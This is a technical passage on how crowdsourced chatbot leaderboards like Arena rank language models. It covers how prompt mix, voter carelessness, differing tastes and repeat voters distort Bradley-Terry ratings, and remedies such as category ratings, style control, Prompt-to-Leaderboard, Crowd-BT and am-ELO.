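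Finally, a 95% interval has its stated coverage for a model chosen before anyone saw the results. Readers tend to look at the top-ranked model, which often ranks first partly through luck. If ten models are equally strong and their errors are independent, the leader's 95% interval lies entirely above its true rating 22% of the time. This probability grows with the number of entries, so a company can exploit it by testing several private variants and publishing only the best, a practice that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticizes.

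## How differences between prompts distort a single ranking

A Bradley-Terry fit, Glicko and TrueSkill all give a model one strength that applies to every prompt. Suppose model A beats model B on 70% of coding prompts but 45% of chat prompts. If 30% of the battles are about coding and the rest are chat, A wins 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 45% = 52.5% of them, a lead of about 17 rating points. If half are about coding, A wins 57.5% and leads by about 52 points. Each lead is correct for its own mix of coding and chat prompts.

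| Share of coding prompts | A's win rate | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | −34.9 |
| 10% | 47.5% | −17.4 |
| 20% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 52.5% | 17.4 |
| 50% | 57.5% | 52.5 |
| 100% | 70% | 147.2 |

B ranks first when coding prompts make up less than 20% of the mix. Around a 30% share, each extra percentage point of coding adds about 1.7 rating points to A's lead, so a shift of four percentage points changes the lead by about seven points. The top two models on Arena's text list were seven points apart in November 2026.

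Collecting more votes doesn't correct this distortion. When 30% of the prompts are about coding, the 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from about 11 to 24 points after 10,000 battles and from about 15 to 20 after 100,000. A company that uses the models for coding half the time should expect A to lead by 52 points, which is outside both intervals.

### Why RD and σ do not record the mix

When a visitor sends a random prompt from the 30% mix, A wins with probability 52.5%. The resulting wins and losses look the same as those of a model with a 52.5% chance of winning on every prompt. Glicko and TrueSkill cannot distinguish the two cases because they use only the models' names and the results.

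Glicko's rating deviation (RD) depends on the number of battles and the ratings involved, so it shrinks at nearly the same rate whatever people ask. TrueSkill's σ responds to upsets, but upsets are equally frequent in both cases. Arena's sandwich variance and the bootstrap have the same limitation, because they measure how much the rating would vary over repeated samples from the same mix of prompts.

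Letting the RD grow with time partly accounts for month-to-month shifts in the site's mix of prompts, but not for the difference between that mix and the prompts a leaderboard reader would use.

### How much models differ between kinds of prompt

The example is not extreme. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, trained a system on Chatbot Arena votes to predict the winner on a given prompt. They predicted that, against an older version of GPT-4o, the reasoning model o1-mini would win 68.8% of battles on arithmetic and ChatGPT-4o would win 44.5%. On suspenseful horror stories, the figures were 46.9% and 62.4%. These percentages put o1-mini about 176 points ahead of ChatGPT-4o on arithmetic and about 110 points behind on horror stories.

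Those are predictions, but Arena's category leaderboards show similar results from actual votes. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a category for difficult prompts, for which the platform scored each prompt against seven criteria, such as whether it asks for a specific output or requires domain knowledge. Claude 3 Opus ranked below Llama 3 70B on English prompts in general but above it on the hard ones.

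That category, Arena Hard, covers about a third of all prompts. In November 2025 the platform added Arena Expert, which selects prompts by depth of reasoning and specificity and covers 5.5%. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared the general and expert ratings of 139 models on 1 December 2025. Grok 4.1 led Claude Opus 4.5 by five points on general prompts, 1,465 to 1,460, but Opus led by 105 points on expert prompts, 1,545 to 1,440. At those ratings, Opus would lose slightly more than half its battles against Grok on general prompts and win about 65% on expert ones.

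The post calls the difference between a model's two ratings its expert advantage. The median was +15 for models that reason at length before answering ("thinking" models) and −9 for the rest. Individual models varied much more, from a high of +85 for Opus 4.5 without extended thinking to as low as −70 for some of Google's small open Gemma models. The thinking version of Opus 4.5 was at about +52.

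Wider gaps make a ranking easier to establish. A five-point lead needs about 37,000 even battles per model to reach 1.96 standard errors of the difference, while a 105-point lead needs about 84. Only one vote in 18 is about an expert prompt, so this pair's order on expert prompts would be clear after about 1,500 votes of all kinds per model. But a list based on fewer votes also spreads out through chance, so wider gaps alone don't show that a test is better. A model with 1,100 expert votes has a standard error of about 10 points. Errors of that size are far too small to explain the 105-point gap, but they could explain many of the smaller differences in the post, such as Gemini 3 Pro's +9.

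Language may matter as much as subject. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. They divided the votes into hundreds of groups by language, language family, task and time, and fitted separate Bradley-Terry ratings to each group. The top five models in the overall ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average when the ranking used votes from a single language family. Grok 4, one of the five, came last among speakers of Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Splitting the votes by language spread the ratings much further apart than splitting them by task or at random.

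Some of that movement must be noise. Moondra and colleagues included every group with at least 50 votes, and 50 votes give each of the 52 models an average of about two battles. With so few battles, many models win or lose all of them and have no stable rating, which widens the spread of ratings. Testing a group's ratings on the same votes used to fit them also makes small groups look more predictable than they are.

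Two other figures in the paper are weaker evidence than they appear. Moondra and colleagues report that 72% of decisive votes are cancelled by an opposite vote on the same pair of models. Close contests alone can produce a share that high. If the better model won 60% of battles on every kind of prompt, 80% of the votes would cancel. They also found that five rankings together cover 96% of votes, while the overall ranking covers 21%. A vote counts as covered if at least one of the rankings gave the actual winner a high enough probability. Under that rule, two opposite rankings with wide enough gaps would together cover every vote, but nobody would know in advance which one to use.

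Benchmarks provide separate evidence that models with similar ratings can have different abilities. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) scored 60 models on 44 tasks. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities behind many correlated scores, and found eight, including long-document comprehension, instruction following and graduate-level reasoning. Two models with Arena ratings of 1,322 and 1,316 had clearly different profiles across these eight.

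### Separate ratings by category

The simplest remedy is to fit the ratings again on the votes from one category. In the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood, the sum then runs only over the battles in category $c$:

$$\ell_c(R_c) = \sum_{b \in c} \left[\, y_b \log p_b + (1 - y_b) \log (1 - p_b) \,\right]$$

Each model gets a rating $R_c$ for each category $c$, and readers can look up the category that fits their use. Arena publishes such ratings by subject, for hard and expert prompts, and for eight occupational fields, including software and medicine.

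The cost is precision. If a category receives a share $f$ of a model's votes, the standard error is $1/\sqrt{f}$ times as large. For a model with 20,000 votes:

| Prompts counted | Share of votes | Battles | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 20,000 | 2.5 |
| Arena Hard | about a third | 6,700 | 4.2 |
| Arena Expert | 5.5% | 1,100 | 10.5 |
| Database queries in SQL | 0.6% | 120 | 32 |

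The SQL share comes from Frick and colleagues, who estimated that a stable SQL ranking would take 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes, which means collecting around a million votes in total. Arena has since passed nine million text votes, but they are spread over 427 models. If the SQL share is still the same, a model would have about 260 SQL battles on average, and its SQL rating would have a standard error above 20 points.

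A prior is useful here. Glicko's prior makes almost no difference to a model with thousands of votes, but within a small category every model has few votes, as a newcomer does. The natural centre for the prior is the model's overall rating. Suppose category ratings typically differ from overall ones by 25 points, and a model's SQL votes alone give a standard error of 32. The best estimate then puts 38% of the weight on the SQL votes and 62% on the overall rating. The weight on the SQL votes grows as more of them come in.

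Category ratings also depend on how the site sorts prompts. In October 2025, Arena tightened its coding category by removing prompts that only looked like code, such as text with Markdown formatting. It also applied the new rule to old votes, so coding scores could change without any new battles.

### Adding features to the fit

A leaderboard can also keep all its votes in one fit and add terms for other things that affect the result. Such a term is called a feature, and its coefficient is estimated along with the ratings:

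$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \frac{R_A - R_B}{s} + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k$$

Here $s = 173.7$ as before, $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers in feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ measures how much that difference sways voters. Without the sum, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

The best-known use is style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced for Chatbot Arena. It has four features: the length of the answer and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists in its Markdown formatting. For each one,

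$$z_k = \text{normalize}\!\left(\frac{f_{A,k} - f_{B,k}}{f_{A,k} + f_{B,k}}\right)$$

where $f_{A,k}$ is the length or count for A's answer. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. An answer of 520 tokens (word pieces) is practically as long as one of 500, while 40 tokens is twice as long as 20.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the features are normalized by standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer gains about 43 rating points, enough to raise an even chance of winning to 56%. A one-standard-deviation increase in lists adds about five points.

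Including these terms changed the ranking considerably. Models with overlapping confidence intervals shared a rank at the time, so a small change in rating could move a model several places:

| Model | Rank without control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
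| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

On hard prompts, GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a shared first place.

The result depends on which features the regression includes. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the list term picked up part of the effect of length. Unmeasured qualities can cause the same problem. A worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better, as LMSYS acknowledged, so controlling for length takes some credit away from models that explain well. LMSYS proposed randomized trials to separate the effects of length and quality.

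Later versions control for more factors. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, adds the number of emojis and the emotional tone of the answer. Scale AI controls for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load. Arena's general version of the model treats each side of a battle as a sum of parts, which can include language models, the tools they use and the software frameworks that run them. Each battle's data contain a 1 for every part on one side, a −1 for every part on the other and a 0 for every absent part, so a single fit can rate all the parts.

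Style control reduces the advantage of answers whose form appeals to voters, but the ranking still depends on the prompt mix. The fit estimates one coefficient for length across all prompts, although a long answer may help in an explanation and annoy someone who wants a quick fact. The coefficient is therefore an average over the mix. In August 2025, for example, Arena found that style affected votes differently on its search leaderboard, where models look things up on the web, than in ordinary chat. It went back to the plain Bradley-Terry model as the default for search while it studied the effect.

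In July 2026, Arena also launched a leaderboard that takes into account the factual accuracy of the answers as well as voters' preferences.

### Ratings as functions of the prompt

Categories treat every coding prompt as the same, although a model may be good at web pages and poor at database queries. Prompt-to-Leaderboard, the system that Frick and colleagues built, gives each model a separate rating for every prompt $z$:

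$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid z) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B(z) - R_A(z))/400}}$$

To produce these ratings, Frick and colleagues replaced the part of a small language model that predicts the next word with one that outputs a number for each of 130 models. They trained it on up to 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes to assign the highest possible probability to the actual results. A plain Bradley-Terry fit is the special case in which the output is the same for every prompt.

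The system draws on votes about similar prompts to rate models for a given prompt, so it can rate them in areas where a separate leaderboard would have too few votes. Frick and colleagues tested how well it predicted 41,507 new votes. It improved on the ordinary leaderboard by several times as much as that leaderboard improved on a predictor that gives every outcome the same probability.

They also used it as a router, a program that sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted rating. In January 2025 they entered four versions of the router in Chatbot Arena as if each were a model. All four beat the best single model available to them, Gemini-exp-1206, which scored 1,364. The best router scored 1,389. When each was scored on its own weakest category, the best router was 51 points ahead of the best single model.

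The 25-point overall gain corresponds to about 54 wins in 100, so choosing the right model for each prompt helps modestly. The gain is also uncertain. The four routers collected 8,616 votes together, or about 2,150 each if evenly divided, which gives a standard error of 7.5 points. Frick and colleagues attributed the winning version's lead over the other three to chance. In February 2026, Arena released its own router, Max, based on more than five million votes.

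Ratings for single prompts can also be combined into a leaderboard for any prompt mix, such as one company's own requests. The calculation averages the predicted win rates over the prompts and then fits ordinary ratings to the averages:

$$R(Q) = \arg\min_R \; \mathbb{E}_{(A,B),\, z \sim Q}\Big[\text{loss}\big(p_{AB}(R),\; p_{AB}(R(z))\big)\Big]$$

$Q$ is the chosen mix, $p_{AB}$ is A's predicted chance of beating B under the given ratings, and the loss is the log-loss. Averaging the ratings gives a slightly different answer. In the opening example with 30% coding, A's two leads average 19.7 points, but its average win rate corresponds to a lead of 17.4 points.

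For mathematics and for Chinese, a sample of 100 to 250 prompts was enough to approximate the category's own leaderboard, which normally takes thousands of votes. Both are large categories that probably had many votes in the training data, so the result may not hold for rare kinds of prompts.

Frick and colleagues also extended the model to "both are bad" votes. They added an imaginary bad model with a fixed strength of 1 and set the probability of such a vote to $1/(1 + \gamma_A + \gamma_B)$, where $\gamma_A$ and $\gamma_B$ are the two models' strengths on that prompt. Such a vote is likely when both models are weak, so the ratings carry some information about absolute quality, unlike plain Bradley-Terry ratings.

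Prompt-to-Leaderboard outputs a rating for each prompt but no interval around it. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Diagram of Nonparametric Ranking for Uncertainty Assessment in Large Language Models*, started from the uncertainty. They describe each prompt by a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1 and let a model's strength vary smoothly with them. To estimate the ratings at a point $x$, the method gives more weight to votes on nearby prompts, roughly by maximizing

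$$\sum_b K\!\left(\frac{x_b - x}{h}\right) \left[\, y_b \log p_b + (1 - y_b) \log (1 - p_b) \,\right] - \text{penalty}$$

where $x_b$ is the position of the prompt in battle $b$. The function $K$ falls as the distance grows, and the bandwidth $h$ sets how far the method looks. The penalty keeps the ratings from becoming extreme.

Wang and colleagues then test whether one model is better than another on every prompt in a domain, using a form of the bootstrap that accounts for checking all those prompts at once. In the opening example, the test should find neither A nor B better on every prompt, however many votes are collected, because each is worse than the other on some prompts.

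They present the results as a confidence diagram, a chart with arrows between models. If the only arrows lead from A to C and from B to C, C ranks below both, and the order of A and B is uncertain. The set of orders that agree with the arrows contains the true order with a stated probability, such as 95%. The diagram therefore covers the whole ranking, while a rank spread covers one model at a time. Wang and colleagues applied it to medical subjects.

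Local averaging needs many votes. If five numbers describe a prompt and the window covers half of each number's range, only about 3% of evenly spread prompts fall inside it. The approach therefore works better for a narrow field with only a few numbers per prompt than for everything visitors might type into Arena.

### Predicting a model's rank on a new task

Someone choosing a model often has a task that no category matches. Neuhof and Benjamini use the existing categories to predict a model's rank on the new one. They first compute a rank interval for the model on each of $N$ known tasks, with the corrected tests described in the previous section. Then they sort the $N$ lower ends and the $N$ upper ends separately and pick one of each:

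$$L = \text{lower end number } \left\lfloor (N+1)\tfrac{\alpha}{2} \right\rfloor, \qquad U = \text{upper end number } \left\lceil (N+1)\left(1 - \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\right) \right\rceil$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of new tasks on which the prediction may fail. If each of the known intervals misses the true rank with probability at most $\alpha'$, the range from $L$ to $U$ contains the model's rank on a new task with probability at least $1 - (\alpha + \alpha')$.

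The resulting range is a prediction interval. A confidence interval for an average rating shrinks toward zero width as votes accumulate, but the width of a prediction interval still reflects how much the model's rank varies between tasks. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, the prediction interval's width stayed the same as they added tasks, while the range from the lowest to the highest end kept growing.

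They demonstrated the method on TabArena, a benchmark of 44 machine learning models for tabular data, with 51 datasets as the tasks. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha' = 0.05$, each model's range runs from the 13th lower end to the 39th upper end. This range describes the middle of a model's results, but its guaranteed coverage is only 45%.

A higher guarantee needs many tasks. With Arena's eight occupational fields, the smallest $\alpha$ that gives a useful interval is 2/9, so the guarantee cannot reach 78%. A 95% guarantee takes at least 40 tasks. The theorem also assumes that the known tasks and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution. Arena picked its categories deliberately, and some overlap because a prompt can be both a coding prompt and a hard one. The method would reasonably describe how much a model's rank varies across Arena's boards, but the stated probability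 would not strictly hold.

### Arena's corrections to its own mix

Arena's mix of prompts depends on what its visitors ask and what the platform filters out. On 14 July 2025, Arena strengthened its filter for prompts that appear too often. It counts how many times each unique prompt occurs and treats the most frequent 0.5% as over-represented. It keeps a limited number of battles for each of these prompts and discards their other battles, which account for about 10% of all votes.

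Repeated prompts can distort ratings substantially. If a tenth of a model's battles used a single prompt on which it won 90% of the time, and it won half of the rest, its rating would be 28 points higher than the rest of its battles alone would give. Votes on the same prompt are also correlated, so intervals that treat them as independent are too narrow. But if many people ask the same thing, removing the repeats makes the ranking represent them less well.

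Some prompts do not belong on a leaderboard. After Google's image model "nano-banana" drew crowds to Arena in the summer of 2025, many visitors asked text-only models for pictures. In September, Arena started removing those battles from its vision and text leaderboards.

The largest announced shift came in May 2026 with the battles that start from direct chats. These lean toward longer and harder prompts, coding and instruction following. If they made up a fifth of the votes between A and B in the opening example, and half of them were about coding, the overall coding share would rise from 30% to 34% and A's lead would grow from 17 points to 24, even though neither model had changed.

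These battles also needed the two corrections mentioned earlier, for voters' preference for the left-hand answer and for the advantage of models that share a developer with the earlier turns. Frick and colleagues had found hardly any preference for one side in 1.5 million ordinary Chatbot Arena votes, so the preference for the left seems to come with the new format. In effect, the equation for text, vision, search and documents became

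$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \frac{R_A - R_B}{s} + \delta\, d + \kappa\,(o_A - o_B)$$

where A is the model on the left and $d$ is 1 for a battle that started from a direct chat and 0 otherwise. The indicator $o_A$ is 1 if A shares a developer with the earlier turns, and $o_B$ is the same for B. The fit estimates $\delta$ and $\kappa$ from the votes.

The developer term matters more for the ranking. If the site places models on the left or right at random, a preference for the left helps every model equally. But people open direct chats with some companies' models far more often than with others, so without the correction those companies would benefit more often. The correction can also remove part of a real preference, since some users may have opened the chat with a company's model because they prefer its answers.

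Neither term corrects for the change in the prompt mix. A leaderboard could hold the mix constant by weighting the votes. If a category makes up a share $f_c$ of the votes and the operator wants it to count for a share $\pi_c$, each vote in that category gets the weight $\pi_c / f_c$. To turn a 30% coding share into 50%, coding votes would get a weight of 1.67 and other votes 0.71, and 1,000 votes would then give the same precision as 840 equally weighted ones. Arena's published weights depend on how often models appear, so they don't correct the prompt mix. Fixed target shares would keep scores from different months comparable, but someone would still have to choose the shares.

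### Preferences that run in circles

One rating per model also implies that preferences are transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C. Differences between prompts can break this rule even if the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly for each kind of prompt. Suppose visitors send three kinds of prompt equally often. The models rank A, B, C on one kind, B, C, A on another and C, A, B on the third, with each model 200 points ahead of the next. Over all prompts, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 53.7% of the time. A Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same rating, so it predicts 50% for each pair.

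The effect shrinks quickly when the models are closer together:

| Points between neighbours on each kind of prompt | Win rate around the circle | Size of the wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 53.7% | 26 points |
| 100 | 50.7% | 5 points |
| 50 | 50.1% | 0.7 points |

When win rates are near 50%, the rating curve is almost a straight line, so a model's advantages on one kind of prompt cancel its disadvantages on another. Top models' ratings would need to differ by hundreds of points between common kinds of prompt before the mix of prompts alone produced noticeable cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

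Researchers have found circles in Arena's votes, where model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) gives the example of three weak models from 2023, RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-snoozy, whose results violate even the weakest form of transitivity. One model in the same data still beat every other model head to head, so the circles did not affect first place. Chance would also produce circles like this one. The observed majorities among three equally strong models form a circle a quarter of the time, and a list with many similar models contains hundreds of triples of similar models.

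Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that ratings can reproduce a set of win rates exactly only if the leads add up around every closed loop, so that A's lead over B plus B's lead over C equals A's lead over C. In the Chatbot Arena votes, the mismatches were larger than sampling noise can explain. Xing attributes them to voters noticing some differences between answers more easily than others, but a varied prompt mix also produces such mismatches.

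Violations can reverse a ranking even when the majority preferences don't form a cycle. In Xing's example, model A beats both B and C by a small margin, and B beats C by a large one. If A wins 52.5% of its battles against each rival, B wins 62% against C, and all three pairs meet equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit puts B about 12 points ahead of A. This happens because B's large margin over C raises its rating more than A's two narrow margins raise A's. The order therefore depends on the choice of opponents as well as the choice of prompts.

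A single ranking seems to lose little for most models, since more flexible systems predicted Arena's votes no better in the log-loss comparison by Tang and colleagues. But that comparison averages over 1.5 million battles, so it could hide a few pairs of models for which the ratings are wrong. For two closely ranked models that have met thousands of times, their direct results on the relevant kind of prompt are a better guide than the difference between their overall ratings.

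## How disagreement between raters distorts a ranking

The Bradley-Terry model, Glicko and TrueSkill have a term for each competitor but none for the person who votes. Two people may vote differently on the same pair of answers because one of them wasn't paying attention, and careless votes make the leads between models look too small. They may also vote differently because they want different things from a chatbot, in which case the rating is an average over people who disagree. One person may also vote a hundred times and another only once, and repeated votes from the same people make the confidence intervals too narrow.

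### Careless votes

Suppose a share $u$ of all votes are random clicks. A model that attentive voters prefer with probability $p$ then wins a share

$$p' = (1-u)\,p + \frac{u}{2}$$

A model with a 100-point lead wins 64.0% of attentive votes. If a fifth of the votes are random, it wins 61.2% of all votes, and its fitted lead falls to 79 points.

| True lead | 10% random votes | 20% random votes | 40% random votes |
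|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 31 | 28 | 21 |
| 100 | 90 | 79 | 59 |
| 200 | 176 | 154 | 112 |
| 400 | 327 | 272 | 187 |

Small leads shrink by about the percentage of votes that are random. Large leads shrink more because random votes limit even the best model's win rate. If 20% of votes are random, that limit is 90%, which corresponds to a lead of 382 points.

Random votes also make the careful ones less useful. The lead shrinks by a fifth but its standard error hardly changes, so the leaderboard needs 1.56 times as many votes to establish the lead equally well. If it could delete the random votes, it would need only 1.25 times as many. As with differences between prompts, Glicko's rating deviation (RD) doesn't reflect this problem.

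If random votes are spread evenly over the models, the order stays the same. But if two models are each 200 points better than their opponents, and one gets 10% random votes while the other gets 20%, their measured leads are 176 and 154 points. This could happen if one model's long answers tempt more people to vote without reading.

We can roughly estimate how common careless votes are from how often voters agree. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues compared crowd votes with experts' votes on battles between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models. Crowd voters agreed with an expert 72% to 83% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. If we take the middle of each range, random clicking in about a fifth of crowd votes would explain the whole difference. The true share of careless votes may be lower, because the person who wrote the prompt sometimes knows better than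 an expert what a good answer is.

Arena's public text votes can't provide a newer figure for agreement between voters because each prompt receives only one vote (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026, *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*).

### Voters with different tastes

Suppose 60% of voters prefer model A to model B with probability 0.8, and the other 40% prefer A with probability 0.3. A wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60% of the votes, a lead of 70 Elo points. If the groups swap sizes, A wins half the votes and the models tie.

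A's overall lead is 70 points, but A leads by 241 points in the larger group and trails by 147 in the smaller one. Moving 1% of all voters from one group to the other changes the overall lead by about 3.6 points, so moving 2% changes it by about seven points, the size of the lead at the top of Arena's text list.

The arithmetic is the same as for a changing mix of prompts. But a site can sort prompts by reading them, whereas it has to infer a voter's taste from their votes. A mixture Bradley-Terry model does this by giving each group $g$ its own ratings and a share $\pi_g$ of the voters:

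$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sum_g \pi_g\, \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{B,g} - R_{A,g})/400}}$$

Fang and colleagues see these models' ability to describe a varied population as a significant advantage, but say the models still need efficient algorithms with proven convergence. Another obstacle is that if each person votes once, the votes show only the average win rate of each pair, and many different sets of groups produce the same averages.

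*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. In one electorate, 60% of voters rank them from a to f and 40% rank them in the reverse order. The other electorate has ten equal groups with varied preferences. For every pair of models, the share of voters who prefer one to the other is the same in both electorates, so a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the models from a to f in both. The top three include every voter's favourite in the second electorate, but in the first they are the three models that 40% of voters rank lowest.

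Haghtalab and colleagues propose a rule to prevent this. A top-$k$ list is locally stable unless more than $1/k$ of users prefer the same outside model to everything on the list. In the first electorate, the top three (a, b and c) are not locally stable because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all of them. The paper's algorithm builds the list in rounds, each time choosing models for the users whom earlier choices left dissatisfied.

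They tested the rule on simulated voters built from Arena's 2025 data, with 20 models and one group of voters for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. When voters within each group largely agreed, the Bradley-Terry top four and top five both broke the rule, while the new rankings satisfied it at every list length. Because the groups came from prompt categories, the test shows how preferences vary between kinds of prompt but gives little evidence about differences between people. The algorithm also needs each user to answer a series of comparisons that depend on their earlier answers, which Arena does not ask visitors to do.

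### How much tastes differ

Fradkin and colleagues estimated individual tastes from 128,317 English-language Arena battles from 2024 and 2025. In their statistical model, each voter chooses between answers using their own weights for accuracy, 13 features of form (such as length and tables), and which AI model wrote the answer. An AI judge scored accuracy from 0 to 10. Accuracy mattered most on average, but people differed widely in how much they valued it.

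If each user received the model that suits them best, 53% would get a model other than the one that is best for the average user. The benefit would be small, because these personal choices would beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model in the comparison, only 55% of the time, a lead of about 35 rating points. Many users' favourites must therefore be close to the overall leader. Choosing the answer for each prompt from ten models wins 54% of the time if the choice is based only on the prompt, and 65% if it also takes the user's tastes into account. These figures are predictions from the fitted statistical model, which assumes that tastes follow normal distributions.

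That model also allows for people who give accuracy no weight. A voter who always picks the answer with a table is consistent, so their votes aren't random, but someone who wants the ranking to measure correctness would still want to exclude those votes.

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, report much larger differences. Using a public set of Chatbot Arena votes on 20 models from 2023, they computed a separate ranking for each of the 115 people who had voted in at least 25 battles. The average correlation between a personal ranking and the overall one was 0.43 under Elo but 0.04 under Bradley-Terry, which is practically no relationship.

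Much of this is probably noise. These voters wrote about 59 prompts each, so each model had about six battles per person and a standard error of about 143 points. If the models' true ratings had a standard deviation of 120 points, personal rankings would correlate with the true ranking at only about 0.64, even if everybody had the same tastes. Bradley-Terry ratings are also unstable for models that won or lost all of their few battles. This is a more likely reason that Bradley-Terry and Elo gave different results than the one Gârbacea and colleagues suggest, which is that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences. Both systems used the same votes and the same curve, so a real difference in taste should appear in both. Splitting each person's votes in half and comparing the two rankings would show how much of the difference comes from taste.

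The choice of raters can also affect models during training. PRISM is a dataset of 8,011 conversations between people and 21 language models, linked to profiles of the participants. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) used preferences from different selections of PRISM raters to train versions of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. The version trained on a representative panel ranked first, with a Bradley-Terry score of 0.267. The version trained on all raters scored −0.127, barely above the untrained model's −0.180. If the scores are natural logarithms, the panel version leads the all-rater version by about 68 Elo points. People who run leaderboards face a similar choice between counting all voters equally and weighting them to match a population.

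### Many votes from one person

Suppose two models meet in 1,000 battles, and 50 people cast 20 votes each. If two votes by the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, then $m$ votes per person multiply the variance of the win rate by

$$1 + (m-1)\,\rho$$

If each rater casts $m = 20$ votes and the correlation between votes by the same rater is $\rho = 0.05$, the variance is 1.95 times what the usual formula gives, so the confidence interval should be about 1.4 times as wide. The 1,000 votes are then as informative as about 513 votes from different people.

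Differences in taste cause the correlation. For two evenly matched models, a $\rho$ of 0.05 means that the probability of preferring A varies from person to person around 50%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. In the example with the 60% and 40% groups, $\rho$ is 0.25, and 20 votes per person would make the interval 2.4 times as wide.

A small share of users cast many of the votes on the early Chatbot Arena. The 2023 dataset holds 33,000 votes from 13,383 users, or about 2.5 each. The 115 people whom Gârbacea and colleagues studied were less than 1% of the users but cast about a fifth of the votes. On those figures, the average vote came from someone who had voted roughly 25 times.

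Correlation among one person's votes usually affects any one model's rating less than the formula implies, because those votes are spread over many models. Someone who votes 20 times on a site that draws evenly from 100 models sees each one 0.4 times on average. The correlation matters more for comparisons between styles, since a person who likes long answers raises the rating of every model that writes them. It also matters more on small leaderboards, where a few people judge the same few models.

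A leaderboard can account for correlation between votes from the same person by grouping votes by person in the cluster-robust variance, or by resampling people instead of votes in the bootstrap. Both methods require knowing who cast each vote, but the 2023 dataset identifies voters only by network address. Glicko's RD and TrueSkill's σ shrink as if every vote came from a different person.

Repeated votes are also useful, because they are what lets a researcher tell a careless voter from one with unusual tastes.

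### Crowd-BT

In *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) extended the Bradley-Terry model with a reliability $\eta_k$ for each rater $k$. Their model, Crowd-BT, takes the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability $p_{ij}$ that $i$ beats $j$ and sets

$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j) = \eta_k\, p_{ij} + (1 - \eta_k)(1 - p_{ij})$$

A rater with $\eta = 1$ follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. At $\eta = 0.5$, the rater is equally likely to choose either model in any pair, so their votes have no effect on the ratings. At $\eta = 0$, the rater always reverses the true preference, and the fit counts each vote as a vote for the other model. A person who clicks at random a fifth of the time has an $\eta$ of 0.9. Between two closely matched models, a vote from a rater with $\eta = 0.75$ moves the ratings half as far as one from a rater with $\eta = 1$.

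The votes alone can't determine whether a ranking or its reverse is correct in this model, because reversing the ranking and replacing every $\eta_k$ with $1 - \eta_k$ gives exactly the same probabilities. To choose between them, Chen, Bennett and colleagues start the search with every $\eta_k$ at 1, assuming that most raters are good. In a simulation where the average reliability was one third, this starting point led to only 11% of pairs being ordered correctly. Setting the starting values by testing each rater on five pairs with known answers raised this to 90%.

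The overall level of carelessness is also hard to estimate. If every rater has an $\eta$ of 0.9, votes on close pairs look the same as votes from perfect raters on models with smaller gaps. Only lopsided pairs can distinguish the two cases, because careless raters would make win rates level off at 90%. Even this test works only if the Bradley-Terry curve is exactly right.

Crowd-BT's reported gain on real data is modest. Chen, Bennett and colleagues had 624 people compare texts by reading difficulty, with up to 40 judgments per person. Crowd-BT put 69.8% of pairs in the same order as an existing expert scale, compared with 68.2% for plain Bradley-Terry. Among methods that update after each judgment, an online version of Crowd-BT scored 68.2% and TrueSkill 67.2%.

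### am-ELO

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *am-ELO*. Each annotator $k$ gets an ability $\theta_k$, which replaces the constant that sets the steepness of the rating curve:

$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta_k (R_i - R_j)}}$$

In am-ELO, a voter with half the usual $\theta$ responds to a 400-point lead as others respond to a 200-point lead, and picks the better model 76% of the time instead of 91%. A voter with $\theta = 0$ votes at random, and one with a negative $\theta$ tends to prefer the weaker model. Any voter with a positive $\theta$ almost always picks the better model when the gap is large enough, whereas in Crowd-BT an unreliable voter makes mistakes even on easy pairs.

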